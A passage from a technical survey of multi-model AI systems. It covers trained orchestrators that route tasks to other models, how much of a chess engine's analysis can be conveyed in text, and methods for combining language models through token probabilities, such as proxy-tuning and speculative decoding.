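Orchestrator-8B scored 37.1 percent on the exam against GPT-5's best of 35.1, and Su and colleagues report that it was 2.5 times as efficient as GPT-5. By a rough calculation, a two-point gap on about 2,200 questions could be chance, but the saving is too large for that. The untrained Qwen3-8B could call the same kinds of models and got most of the way to the same score, so much of the benefit of training was lower cost, which fell by two-thirds.

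On τ²-Bench, which tests customer-service conversations that require tools, Orchestrator-8B scored 80.2 percent and called GPT-5 in only about 40 percent of its steps. GPT-5 with basic tools scored 77.7 percent. OpenAI had reported 84.2 percent for GPT-5, but Su and colleagues could not reproduce that score, so the orchestrator's lead may depend on their setup.

Orchestrator-8B was also tested with a set of models that were not used in its training and did not include GPT-5. It still did better than the other callers, which suggests that it could work from the models' descriptions. But an orchestrator can only pass on abilities that some model in its pool has, and with this set its score on the exam fell to 22.0 percent.

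Single models have since scored far higher on the exam. Anthropic reports in *Claude Fable 5.2* that the model it released in November 2026 scored 74.2 percent with tools.

### Biased delegation

GPT-5's score in the table dropped by 14 points when it could call other models. Most of its calls went to GPT-5-mini, a cheaper and weaker model from the same company, which it called 5.6 times per task on average. In a pilot with 300 exam questions, Su and colleagues told each calling model to get the best results at the lowest cost. GPT-5 sent 98 percent of its calls to GPT-5-mini or to another copy of GPT-5, while Qwen3-8B sent 73 percent of its calls to GPT-5.

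Su and colleagues see a bias toward models from the caller's own family and another toward the strongest model, regardless of cost. The second is well supported, since Claude Opus 4.1 also called GPT-5 about six times per task and GPT-5-mini almost never. The first is less certain because GPT-5-mini was cheap as well as related, and the prompt had asked for low cost. Offering an equally cheap model from another company, with equally good results, would have shown whether family or price explained the preference for GPT-5-mini.

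Neither habit is always a mistake. Relying on GPT-5 raised Qwen3-8B's score from 4.7 to 30.6 percent. GPT-5's habit, however, made it do worse than it would have alone. After training, Orchestrator-8B made an average of 1.6 calls per task to GPT-5, 1.7 to GPT-5-mini and 1.3 to Qwen3-32B.

### Learned orchestrators in 2026

Several later systems also train the orchestrator and leave the called models unchanged, so the called models can be commercial ones that the developer cannot change. *E³-Orch* (2026) rewards performance, low cost, and plans that are complete enough to run. It branches an attempt at each decision and compares the results to find out which decision made the difference. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the orchestrator fills in four fields for every subagent: the instruction, the context, the tools and the model. The orchestrator is trained to imitate expert choices. A cheaper method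 leaves its parameters unchanged and rewrites the orchestrator's prompt based on the scores and costs of earlier runs.

*Maestro* (2026) trains an orchestrator to choose a model together with a "skill" for it to apply. The trained version scored 70.1 percent, against 52.7 for the same orchestrator without reinforcement learning. The paper presents this as an advantage over choosing skills by how similar their descriptions are to the request, but the comparison is with an untrained orchestrator, not a system that chooses that way. Early in training, the orchestrator made many calls per task and sometimes wrote garbled ones. Later it had roughly learned to weigh the gain from a call against its cost, solving simple tasks in one step and keeping follow-up calls for unclear cases, such as a large image that needed a second look.

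The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out that when the subagents stay fixed, their combined abilities limit what a better orchestrator can achieve.

A team of models can still beat each of its members, because the members fail on different questions. The Japanese company Sakana AI sells an orchestrator, Fugu, that customers use like a single model. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs* compares the June 2026 version with three of the models it uses. The larger version, Fugu Ultra, scored 73.7 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks, compared with 69.2 for the best of the three. It led 50.0 to 49.8 on Humanity's Last Exam and trailed by 0.2 points on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. The single models' scores came from their makers, so differences in setup could explain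 the smallest gaps.

Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* reports that a later version of Fugu Ultra was best or joint best on five of eight benchmarks, one of which the company built itself. Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were not in its pool of models. Sakana also had Fugu play blindfold chess against three leading language models and a Stockfish limited to a rating of 2100. Fugu won all four games, though that is too few to establish a rating. Outsiders can't easily find out why Fugu does well, because its orchestration methods, training data and size are among the things Sakana has not disclosed, according to *Fugu blends models task by task* (2026).

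### Frontier models that hand out the work

A frontier model, one of the most capable available, can also assign tasks to other models without special training. In July 2026, Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, wanted to conserve his limited allowance of Claude Fable 5, so he told Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to use its own judgment to pick a cheaper model for each coding task and run it as a subagent. Claude saved this instruction as a standing note. It planned to use Sonnet for substantial programming and Haiku for trivial edits, and to do design and review itself. Willison found that he got a lot done and used up his allowance more slowly, but he didn't measure the quality of the work.

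Claude's note divides work by kind more than by difficulty, separating judgment (deciding what is correct) from labor (carrying out something already specified). Mane recommends the same division after running agents on three tiers of models. If nobody can write the test for a step before it runs, the step is judgment and should go to the strongest model. The risk is that a step can look mechanical but require judgment. For example, "Update the config to match" may require deciding which of two values someone intended, and a cheap model will confidently pick one.

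Opinions differ on when to call the strong model. Anthropic's suggested prompt for its advisor says that most of the value comes from the first call, before the caller has settled on an approach. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Multi-Agent Orchestration*, from a company that sells add-ons for Claude Code, describes an experiment with the opposite result. Lance Martin of Anthropic had Fable 5 advise Sonnet 5 on a long optimization task. The ideas Fable ranked highest at the start tended to work worse than those it ranked lower. The benefit came from later check-ins, because Sonnet tended to keep pursuing small gains without reconsidering its approach. The pair achieved about 90 percent of Fable's improvement for about a third of the token cost. This was one experiment on one task, and early advice may be unusually unreliable when nobody can tell in advance which ideas will work.

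### Mixed teams and single models at equal cost

A common claim about mixed teams is that they are nearly as good for half the price. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports two such claims from Anthropic. When Fable 5 planned and Sonnet 5 subagents did the work, the team reached 96 percent of Fable's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, at 46 percent of the cost. When Sonnet did the work and Fable advised, the pair reached 92 percent of Fable's score on SWE-bench Pro at 63 percent of the cost.

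Neither result shows that the team beats Fable at equal cost, because Fable alone can also be run for less money. Current models have an effort setting that controls how long they reason, and lowering it reduces the cost. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1, without tools, scored about 61 percent on Humanity's Last Exam at maximum effort, for $2.23 a question, and about 53 percent at low effort, for 30 cents. Low effort kept 87 percent of the top score for 13 percent of the price. On a set of 50 hard coding tasks, lowering effort reduced the score much more. Fable 5 fell from 30.9 percent at $19.00 a task to 11.5 percent at $5.35. A mixed team has a better chance of beating Fable at equal cost on tasks like these, where the strong model needs its full effort.

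Su and colleagues came closest to a fair test by limiting each caller to 10, 20, 50 or 100 turns and comparing scores on Humanity's Last Exam at the same cost. Orchestrator-8B beat GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 at every budget. But limiting turns is a cruder way to cut costs than lowering a model's effort, because it can stop the model in the middle of its work. All of these models also date from 2025.

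The 2026 comparisons don't show whether a team of models beats the best single model at equal cost, because none of them lowered that model's effort until it cost the same as the team. In April, Anthropic reported that Sonnet with an Opus advisor scored 2.7 points higher on a set of programming tasks than Sonnet alone, the weaker of the two models, and cost 11.9 percent less. Sonnet's extended reasoning was on when it ran alone and off when it had an advisor, so part of the saving may have come from that setting. Sakana AI reported that Fugu Max, its cheaper orchestrator, had a better balance of cost and performance than single models of similar price per token on seven of ten benchmarks. Those models were also not the strongest available.

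The amount of reading in a task seems to matter most. Claude Fast reports that on BrowseComp, Fable and Sonnet together scored 86.8 percent at $18.53 a problem, while Fable alone scored 90.8 percent at $40.56. Each problem required about 31 million tokens of reading, which Sonnet did at a lower price. On an easier set of problems that required about 370,000 tokens of reading each, Martin found that the same pair cost 60 percent more than Fable alone and did no better.

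Handing over work adds a cost because each message between the models is billed twice, as output from one and input to the other. If Fable writes a 2,000-token brief and gets back a report of the same length, the exchange costs 15.6 cents at Fable 5's prices and Sonnet 5's standard ones. Every million tokens that Sonnet reads in Fable's place saves $7, so one handoff recovers its cost after about 22,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long report. The easier problems involved well over that many tokens, so a single handoff can't explain why the team lost money on them. But a team hands over work many times, and its members often read the same pages.

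## How much of a specialist's knowledge fits in a text answer

Every token a calling model reads costs money, so a developer has to decide how much text a called model should return. Almost any text reply from a chess engine leaves out most of its search. Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions per second on the fastest hardware, but its shortest useful answer is a four-character move such as `h5f7`.

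### From one move to a tree of replies

Each kind of reply in the table lets the caller answer a question that the ones above it leave open.

| The engine returns | The caller can answer |
| --- | --- |
| One move | What should I play? |
| An evaluation | Who is winning? Did my last move make things worse? |
| The expected line | What is the point of this move? |
| Several ranked moves | Was my own idea nearly as good? |
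| A tree of replies | What do I do if my opponent plays something else? |

A chess engine's evaluations are easy to misread. A score of +100 centipawns used to mean an advantage worth one pawn. According to Stockfish's FAQ, it now means a 50 percent chance of winning against another copy of Stockfish. The figure therefore doesn't apply to a game between beginners.

Equal differences in centipawns don't matter equally. In an example from python-chess' *UCI/XBoard engine communication*, the manual for a Python library that runs chess engines, a rise from −100 to +100 adds about 0.38 to the expected score of a game, while a rise from +300 to +500 adds only 0.015. A caller that judged moves by subtracting centipawns would label some harmless moves blunders. Stockfish doesn't supply labels such as "blunder", so chess websites work them out from its scores.

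The line of play a chess engine expects can show why a move works, for example that a player who gives up a queen wins it back two moves later. In *Explore the Reasoning Capability of LLMs in the Chess Testbed*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024) had language models pick the better of two moves. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was right 56.4 percent of the time with no further information and 65.4 percent with a sentence about the strategic aim of each move. With a short engine line and a description of the resulting position, it was right 77.2 percent of the time. Adding the strategic sentence to these gave 76.6 percent, which was no improvement.

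Asking a chess engine for several ranked moves shows how close the alternatives are, but the engine has to divide its effort among them. Stockfish's FAQ recommends requesting only one if the goal is the strongest move. Extra lines can also add noise for the language model that writes the explanation, so *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), which used a language model to turn engine solutions into written reasoning, supplied only the best line. If a learner asks "Why can't I take the pawn?", the caller can use python-chess to have the engine analyze that capture alone, and the line it returns shows what goes wrong.

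None of this helps once the opponent leaves the expected line. The caller then needs a tree with an answer to each likely reply.

### Turning a strategy tree into prose

Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, built such trees from Stockfish and had language models describe them, a task they call strategy verbalization. They worked with chess puzzles, which have a fixed length and a large difference between good and bad play. Their software builds a tree as follows:

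1. It takes the engine's best move for the player who is solving the puzzle.
2. It keeps only the opponent's best few replies, usually three, and drops the rest.
3. It adds the engine's best answer to each reply, and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the puzzle ends.

In one puzzle, a white rook on d6 is giving check, and Black's best move is to take it with the king. White's three best replies are a queen trade, a bishop capture and a knight check, and the move tree contains one Black answer to each. A language model, the verbalizer, receives the tree in JSON and the position in FEN, with instructions to write a short description that another player could follow.

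Cui and colleagues judged a description by how well a player did with it. After each of the player's moves, the software tries the opponent's three best replies, has the player answer each one, and scores the results with Stockfish. Play continues from the answer that scored worst for the player, so a player who has learned only the main line will do badly. The test covers only three replies to each move, so the score may overstate how well the player would do in the true worst case.

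The score converts the final evaluation *c*, in centipawns, to an estimated chance of winning:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368*c*)).

An even position scores 0.5, and an advantage of 300 centipawns scores 0.75. The main test used two OpenAI models, o3 from April 2025 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Each played 100 puzzles from Lichess five times, and the table gives the averages.

| Help given to the player | o3 as player | gpt-oss-120b as player |
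| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Concept labels, such as "fork" | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| Tree in JSON | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| o3's prose | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| o3's prose, revised | 0.851 | 0.654 |
| gpt-oss-120b's prose | 0.795 | 0.619 |
| gpt-oss-120b's prose, revised | 0.678 | 0.525 |
| Engine plays instead | 0.877 | 0.877 |

The tree closed 90 percent of the gap between o3 alone and the engine, and o3's prose closed 75 percent. Cui and colleagues conclude that putting a strategy into words helps but loses some of it. But the loss was small and avoidable, since o3's revised prose worked as well as the tree for o3 and better than the tree for gpt-oss-120b.

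gpt-oss-120b had more trouble following the strategy than getting it. The tree had the right answer to every reply in the test, so following it exactly would have matched the engine's score of 0.877, but gpt-oss-120b scored only 0.602 with it. o3 had the same trouble with Xiangqi (Chinese chess). It scored 0.083 alone, 0.388 with prose and 0.453 with the tree, while the engine scored 0.651. Cui and colleagues suspect that o3 used the tree as a hint instead of following it exactly.

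Labels alone had no measurable effect on o3. They helped gpt-oss-120b somewhat, and it did better still, scoring 0.475, when o3 first expanded the labels into prose. o3 was apparently adding moves from its own knowledge of chess, which is risky. When o3 and gpt-oss-120b got only the labels for the puzzle with the rook on d6, both recommended a capture with the queen, but the only legal capture was the king taking the rook.

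### When self-criticism helps

For the revised descriptions in the table, the verbalizer reread its own description, listed what was missing or unclear, and wrote a new version, up to three times. This improved o3's prose and made gpt-oss-120b's worse, for both players.

In the rook puzzle, for example, o3 first described the rook on d6 as a knight, then corrected the mistake in its revision. gpt-oss-120b's first description made the same mistake but gave the right moves and correctly said that Black was doing well. Its revision identified the rook correctly, but it replaced the engine's three replies with a long analysis of its own and said that Black's position was lost, when Black was winning easily.

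A critic that plays chess badly can't tell which details are wrong, even when it is given the tree. A better critic also needs something to check the details against. When o3 had only concept labels, revising its prose lowered its own score as a player from 0.648 to 0.558.

### What human players got from the descriptions

Cui and colleagues also tested 30 university students on 30 puzzles from a children's book on chess tactics. Each student solved ten puzzles with no help, ten with the book's solution and ten with o3's description of the engine's tree. The engine itself would have scored 0.722.

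| Player and test | No help | Book's solution | o3's prose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students, main line only | 0.452 | 0.573 | 0.604 |
| Students, worst of three replies | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 |
| o3, main line only | 0.480 | 0.646 | 0.722 |
| o3, worst of three replies | 0.387 | 0.588 | 0.619 |

Both kinds of description helped the students. With so few people, the differences between the book and o3 could be chance, but the change of order is consistent with how the texts differ. The book's solutions are short and give the main idea. For one puzzle, the book explains in one sentence that White gives up the queen and wins it back with a knight fork. o3's version lists three replies with an answer to each, and it mistakenly calls the captured black knight a pawn. One student pointed out errors of this kind.

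o3 did better with its own descriptions than with the book's in both tests. A developer who used only language models to test explanations could therefore choose a style that suits people less well.

### The size of a complete answer

A tree that covers more replies grows quickly. Suppose the opponent moves *m* times in a puzzle and the tree keeps *k* replies each time. The tree has one first move, then *k* replies and *k* answers, then *k*² of each, and so on:

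N = 1 + 2(k + k² + … + kᵐ).

The rook puzzle has one opponent move, so its tree contains three moves with one reply and 11 with five. Longer puzzles are much worse:

| Opponent's moves | 1 reply kept | 3 replies | 6 replies | 35 replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 13 | 71 |
| 2 | 5 | 25 | 85 | 2,521 |
| 3 | 7 | 79 | 517 | 88,271 |
| 4 | 9 | 241 | 3,109 | 3,089,521 |

A chess position typically has about 35 legal moves, so the last column is roughly the size of a complete strategy for a few moves of play. Cui and colleagues found that with six replies at each turn, some trees written in JSON no longer fit in o3's context window.

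Prose grows more slowly than the tree it describes. For the rook puzzle, going from one reply to five nearly quadrupled the tree but only about doubled the length of o3's description. The verbalizers kept the text shorter partly by dropping needless narration, but in longer puzzles they also left out whole branches, so a player who reaches one of those has no instructions.

Even Stockfish doesn't build a complete search tree. It stops analyzing moves early if they look poor, and at a depth of 50 half-moves, Stockfish 15.1 examined about 1.5 moves per half-move on average. According to the Stockfish FAQ, the engine can therefore miss short checkmates that a simple exhaustive search would find. A complete record of its search would still be of little help to a learner who asks about an unusual move.

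A caller that can use the engine during a game doesn't need the tree in advance. It can request an analysis of the new position after each of the opponent's replies, so a line with four opponent moves takes four calls. The tree matters when the answer has to stand alone, as in a lesson that a student reads before playing.

### Whether the explanation is the engine's reason

Cui and colleagues call a description faithful if a reader can recover the engine's moves from it, but a faithful description can still give the wrong reason for a move. Older versions of Stockfish used some evaluation rules written by people, and a program could report the parts of a score that came from those rules. Stockfish 16.1 removed the last of them, and neural networks now produce the whole evaluation, so the language model has to supply the reasons.

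The problem of fitting a specialist's knowledge into text is older than tool calling in commercial models. In *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines*, Lee, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on about 374,000 comments from an online chess forum. They tagged the comments with facts such as the quality of the move and any better move the comment suggested. When the system wrote new comments, the neural-network engine Leela supplied those tags, so the language model didn't have to judge the position itself.

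Human judges preferred commentary written with the chess engine's tags to that of an earlier system in 72 to 75 percent of samples. They preferred it to commentary from a similar model without the tags in only 54 to 59 percent, which is close to chance with 100 samples per comparison. The errors tended to be about things the tags didn't cover. In one comment, for example, the system correctly praised a move, then made a false claim about White's rooks.

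Newer models do the same thing less often. *Hallucinations on the Board* had models comment on 325 moves, with and without chess tools, and checked the factual claims in their comments. Tools reduced the share of GPT-5.4's claims that were false from 22.0 to 9.2 percent. They also raised its score for detecting bad moves from 12.5 to 97.6 out of 100, mostly because it could repeat the engine's verdict. But it still covered only 44 percent of the ideas that expert commentators had considered important, the same as without tools. Claude Opus 4.7's coverage rose from 45 to 58 percent. The checker, GPT-5.4 with its own tools, missed some errors that human players caught, so the true error rates could be higher. Text can therefore convey an engine's verdict very well, but *Hallucinations on the Board* found that choosing the important ideas remains difficult even with correct facts.

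A fluent explanation of a chess move may also add little information beyond the move itself. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model, choose and explain moves in endgame puzzles without an engine. Llama 3.3 then tried to guess each move from the board and the explanation. It succeeded 68 percent of the time when the explanation named the move, 7 percent when Parfenova removed such hints, and 5 percent when it saw only the board. Llama plays chess poorly and often gave no usable answer, so a stronger model might have learned more from the explanations.

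Irrelevant explanations can make a model's answers worse. When Parfenova gave a model an explanation from a different puzzle, the model ranked the correct move among its top three less often, by 16 to 18 percentage points for two of the three styles of explanation. A caller that adds a plausible but mistaken reason to an engine's answer could mislead the next model that reads it.

One response is to test whether a reason is useful rather than whether it was the engine's. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) treats an explanation as what becomes true after one move but not after another. It checks whether those differences still separate good positions from bad ones in continuations that the explainer wasn't given. A new method for producing the explanations raised Claude Fable 5's score from 3.1 percent with direct prompting to 29.6 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 6.2 to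 20.5 percent.

A learner can use an idea that works in new positions even if the engine never relied on it. But to learn why the engine chooses a strange move, someone has to examine its internal states. A text answer leaves these out, though latent tokens can pass them to a language model.

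## Combining models through their token probabilities

A text reply contains only the chosen tokens, not the probabilities they were drawn from. A program that can read these probabilities from two models can combine them before drawing each token, so both models contribute to every word. For example, a chess site could have a large general model write a lesson while a small model trained on chess books adjusts its probabilities for each word.

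### Averaging two models

The simplest combination is a weighted average. Ormazabal, Artetxe and Agirre (2023), in *CombLM*, tried it with OPT-30B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, which they treated as if only its probabilities were available. They fine-tuned a much smaller relative, OPT-1.3B, on one kind of text, which means they trained it further on that text. The probability of each next token was then

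p = λ × p_small + (1 − λ) × p_large.

The method that consistently worked best computed a new λ for each token. A small neural network set λ using only the entropies of the two models' distributions, H = −Σ p log p. Entropy is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one token and high when it spreads probability over many, so entropy indicates how sure the model is.

The table gives perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among. Lower is better.

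| Model | Amazon reviews | Enron emails | Court opinions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-1.3B, fine-tuned | 17.00 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| OPT-30B | 20.37 | 5.53 | 6.50 |
| Equal average | 15.88 | 3.47 | 4.92 |
| Learned mixture | 15.50 | 3.24 | 4.78 |
| Better model at every token | 12.59 | 2.89 | 4.12 |

The learned mixture beat both models on all three kinds of text. When Ormazabal and colleagues used OPT-1.3B without fine-tuning, the mixture's perplexity on the reviews was 20.37, the same as OPT-30B's alone, so the benefit came from fine-tuning the small model. The mixing network worked almost as well when trained on 100 passages as on 1,000. A mixture that always followed the better model for each token would have done far better, but no real system can do that without already knowing the next token.

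Averaging two models' probabilities for whole answers can't beat the better model, as *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows. Sampling from the average is equivalent to flipping a coin to choose which model writes the whole answer. If one model is right 80 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, the result is right 70 percent of the time.

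Averaging at each token can escape that limit, but doesn't always. In Chan and colleagues' tests, two such methods scored below the mean score of the two models they combined, though those models differed a lot in accuracy, which is known to be a hard case. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) averaged the predictions of three small models and beat the best of them on five of seven tests.

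*Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) reduces the computation needed to sample from an average of several models' token probabilities. For each token, software picks one model at random and runs only that one. Each possible token is as likely to be chosen as if software had run every model and averaged their probabilities. If the models share a vocabulary and their weights in the average are fixed, the method works through APIs that don't report probabilities, as long as they can continue a partial reply by one token.

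### Multiplying and dividing probabilities

Multiplying two models' probabilities favors tokens that have a high probability under both, and a near-zero probability from either model almost rules a token out. Proxy-tuning applies the effect of fine-tuning to a large model without changing that model. It multiplies the large model's probability for each token by the probability from a fine-tuned small model, then divides by the probability from the same small model without fine-tuning.

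A language model first computes a raw score *s* for each token, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities:

p(x) = e^s(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of e^s over the whole vocabulary.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, take the large model's score for each token and add the change that fine-tuning made to the small model's score:

s(x) = s_large(x) + s_tuned(x) − s_untuned(x).

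Since e^s(x) = Z × p(x) for each model, raising *e* to both sides turns the sum into a product:

e^s(x) = (Z_large × Z_tuned / Z_untuned) × p_large(x) × p_tuned(x) / p_untuned(x).

The three Z terms are the same for every token, so they cancel when software rescales the results to add up to 1. What remains is

p(x) ∝ p_large(x) × p_tuned(x) / p_untuned(x).

Probabilities are therefore enough, and the raw scores aren't needed. Here is the calculation for a vocabulary of three tokens:

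| Token | Large | Tuned | Untuned | Large × tuned / untuned | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.240 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.525 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.12 |

Fine-tuning raised the small model's probability for token B from 0.4 to 0.7, a factor of 1.75. Proxy-tuning applies the same factor to the large model's probability for B, which was 0.3, and B becomes more likely than A.

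Liu and colleagues steered the original Llama 2 70B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, using two versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The chat version served as the tuned model and the original version as the untuned one.

| Test | 7B, tuned | 70B, untuned | 70B, proxy-tuned | 70B, tuned directly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following instructions (win rate) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
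| School math problems | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Truthful and informative answers | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

Across five measures, proxy-tuning closed an average of 88 percent of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned 70B models, but only about half the gap on math. It also did little for programming. A larger general model combined with a 7B model trained on Python scored 70.7 and 50.6 on two coding tests, while the 7B model alone scored 68.9 and 53.6. Liu and colleagues suspect that the larger model has little to add once the small one has learned the domain.

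A developer can adjust the strength of proxy-tuning by raising the ratio p_tuned / p_untuned to a power α. In tests with misleading questions, answers grew more truthful as α increased, but they were most informative at α = 0.4. At higher values, the combined model more often declined to answer.

Hayase and colleagues later extended proxy-tuning to models from different developers, steering Llama 3.1 8B with two versions of OLMo 2 1B, from the Allen Institute for AI. On math problems, Llama alone scored 55.3 percent, the tuned OLMo 51.9 percent, and the combination 76.6 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the scores were 27.8, 35.2 and 59.5 percent, respectively. On an instruction-following test, the combination only matched the tuned OLMo. All of these models are small by 2026 standards.

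Combining models one token at a time can produce complete answers that have a low probability under both models. Chan and colleagues gave the old model GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the resulting next-token probabilities at each step. The product favored words that fit both prompts, such as "a", which led to endings like "a great guy." Multiplying the probabilities of complete answers instead favored endings like "Carl Sagan." These whole-answer scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's probabilities after the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is", compared with 0.09 for the token-by-token scores.

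No program can score every possible answer, so Chan and colleagues approximate the product of whole-answer probabilities. Their software writes ten answers in parallel, updates a weight for each as it goes, and occasionally replaces the least promising answers with copies of better ones. With products and similar rules, pairs of models or prompts usually outperform the better member of the pair, except on MMLU.

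### Letting a small model draft for a large one

Speculative decoding also combines two models' probabilities, but to save time rather than improve the answer. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022), a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them all at once. Checking five tokens this way takes the large model about as long as writing one, because much of the time goes to moving its parameters through memory.

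Let q be the small model's probability for a drafted token and p the large model's. Software accepts the token with probability

min(1, p/q).

At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token from a distribution proportional to max(0, p − q).

Suppose the large model's probabilities p for tokens A, B and C are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the small model's probabilities q are (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The small model drafts B 70 percent of the time, and software accepts it with probability 0.3/0.7, so B appears in the output 30 percent of the time. Software always accepts A and C, which accounts for another 20 and 10 percent of outputs. In the remaining 40 percent of cases, it rejects B and replaces it with A, the only token for which p − q is positive. This brings A to 60 percent. The output has exactly the large model's probabilities, even though most of the tokens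 come from the small model.

The two models have to supply different numbers at each stage:

| Stage | From the small model | From the large model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft | The tokens | Nothing |
| Accept or reject a token | Its probability, q | Its probability, p |
| Replace a rejected token | All probabilities at that position | All probabilities at that position |
| Add a token after a fully accepted draft | Nothing | All probabilities at the next position |

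If a share α of drafted tokens pass and each draft has γ tokens, one run of the large model yields an average of

(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

tokens, assuming that each token has the same chance of passing. With α = 0.8 and γ = 5, that is about 3.7. Leviathan and colleagues made an 11-billion-parameter translation and summarization model two to three times as fast.

Speculative decoding requires having the large model score a supplied draft, which usually only the provider can do. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) argues that the saving is large enough that providers who don't use the technique struggle to compete on speed or price.

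### Adding a chess engine

Stockfish has no probabilities for English words, but it can influence the tokens that spell a move. Chess software can set the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescale the rest, as strict mode does with tokens that would break a schema. It can also multiply each legal move's probability by a factor based on the engine's evaluation:

p′(m) ∝ p(m) × e^(βv(m)).

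Here v(m) is the expected score of the game after move *m*, from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the engine's scores affect the result. Suppose the language model gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the engine gives them expected scores of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.40. With β = 10, the new probabilities are about 0.25, 0.68 and 0.06, so the second move, which the engine scores highest, becomes the most likely. At β = 0 the engine has no influence, and at very high values its highest-scoring move gets nearly all the probability.

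Reweighting is useful when the language model's preference matters as well as the engine's, for example in choosing a sound move that a beginner can understand. If the only goal were to play well, the harness could just play the engine's move. Reweighting affects only the choice of move, so the model can still give a false explanation of a good one.

A move often takes several tokens, and masking them one at a time can produce a move that the model gave low probability. Suppose the model puts most of its probability on `Nxe5`, which is illegal, and the only legal knight move is `Nh3`. The token `N` passes the mask because one legal move starts with it. The mask then allows only `h3`.

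*Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (Geng, Döner and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with a list of permitted names. A model that would have written "Musée du Louvre" starts with "Musée", but the list has only "Louvre Museum" and "Musée d'Orsay", so the constraint forces it to name the wrong museum. Keeping two partial outputs at each step instead of one raised a Llama 2 7B model's F1 score for extracting facts, which combines precision and recall, from 25.8 to 32.8. In chess, a harness can avoid the problem by computing the probability of each complete legal move, since there are usually only about 35.

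### When the vocabularies differ

All of these formulas compare probabilities for the same token, but models from different developers usually divide text into different tokens. Qwen2.5-3B has a vocabulary of 151,665 tokens and Falcon3-7B has one of 131,072, but they share only 63,552.

Many methods match tokens approximately. *Dynamic Collaboration of Multi-Language Models based on Minimal Complete Semantic Units* (2025) describes some that learn to convert between vocabularies from the tokens they share, and another that combines only each model's few most probable tokens. Cool-Fusion, covered in *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025), has each model write a short piece of text and compares these pieces instead of tokens.

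A more exact approach converts each model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte, the unit in which computers store text. In English, a byte is usually one character. Suppose the text so far is "hypot". The next letter might start a new token or belong to a longer one such as "hypothesis", so software has to consider every valid way of dividing the text into tokens. Hayase and colleagues add up the probabilities of these divisions for each possible next byte. This barely changes the model's predictions, but generating one byte at a time is slower than generating whole tokens, which in OLMo 2 cover about 4.5 characters of English on average.

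Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models*, reduce this overhead by using the tokens both models share. Suppose one model gives "check" a probability of 0.5 and "checkmate" 0.3, and never splits "checkmate" in two. If the other model has no token for "checkmate", the method adds that token's probability to that of "check", which then has 0.8. After "check", the token "mate" follows with probability 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, so the chance of "checkmate" is still 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3. Deleting "checkmate" without moving its probability would make the word impossible for this model to write.

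Multiplying the probabilities of Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-7B with this method was about as accurate as using bytes, and faster. Simpler ways of matching the vocabularies failed badly on some tests. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) converts one model's probabilities to bytes and then to the other model's tokens.

Speculative decoding has its own solutions for models with different vocabularies. *Accelerating LLM Inference with Lossless Speculative Decoding Algorithms for Heterogeneous Vocabularies* (Timor, Mamou and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that converts the small model's draft to text and then to the large model's tokens. The large model draws its own token at each position, and software accepts the draft for as long as the tokens match. This method needs no probabilities from the small model, but it rejects more draft tokens than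 the usual rule. If a model that gave three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 drafted for a copy of itself, the usual rule would accept every token, but two independent draws would match only 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46 percent of the time.

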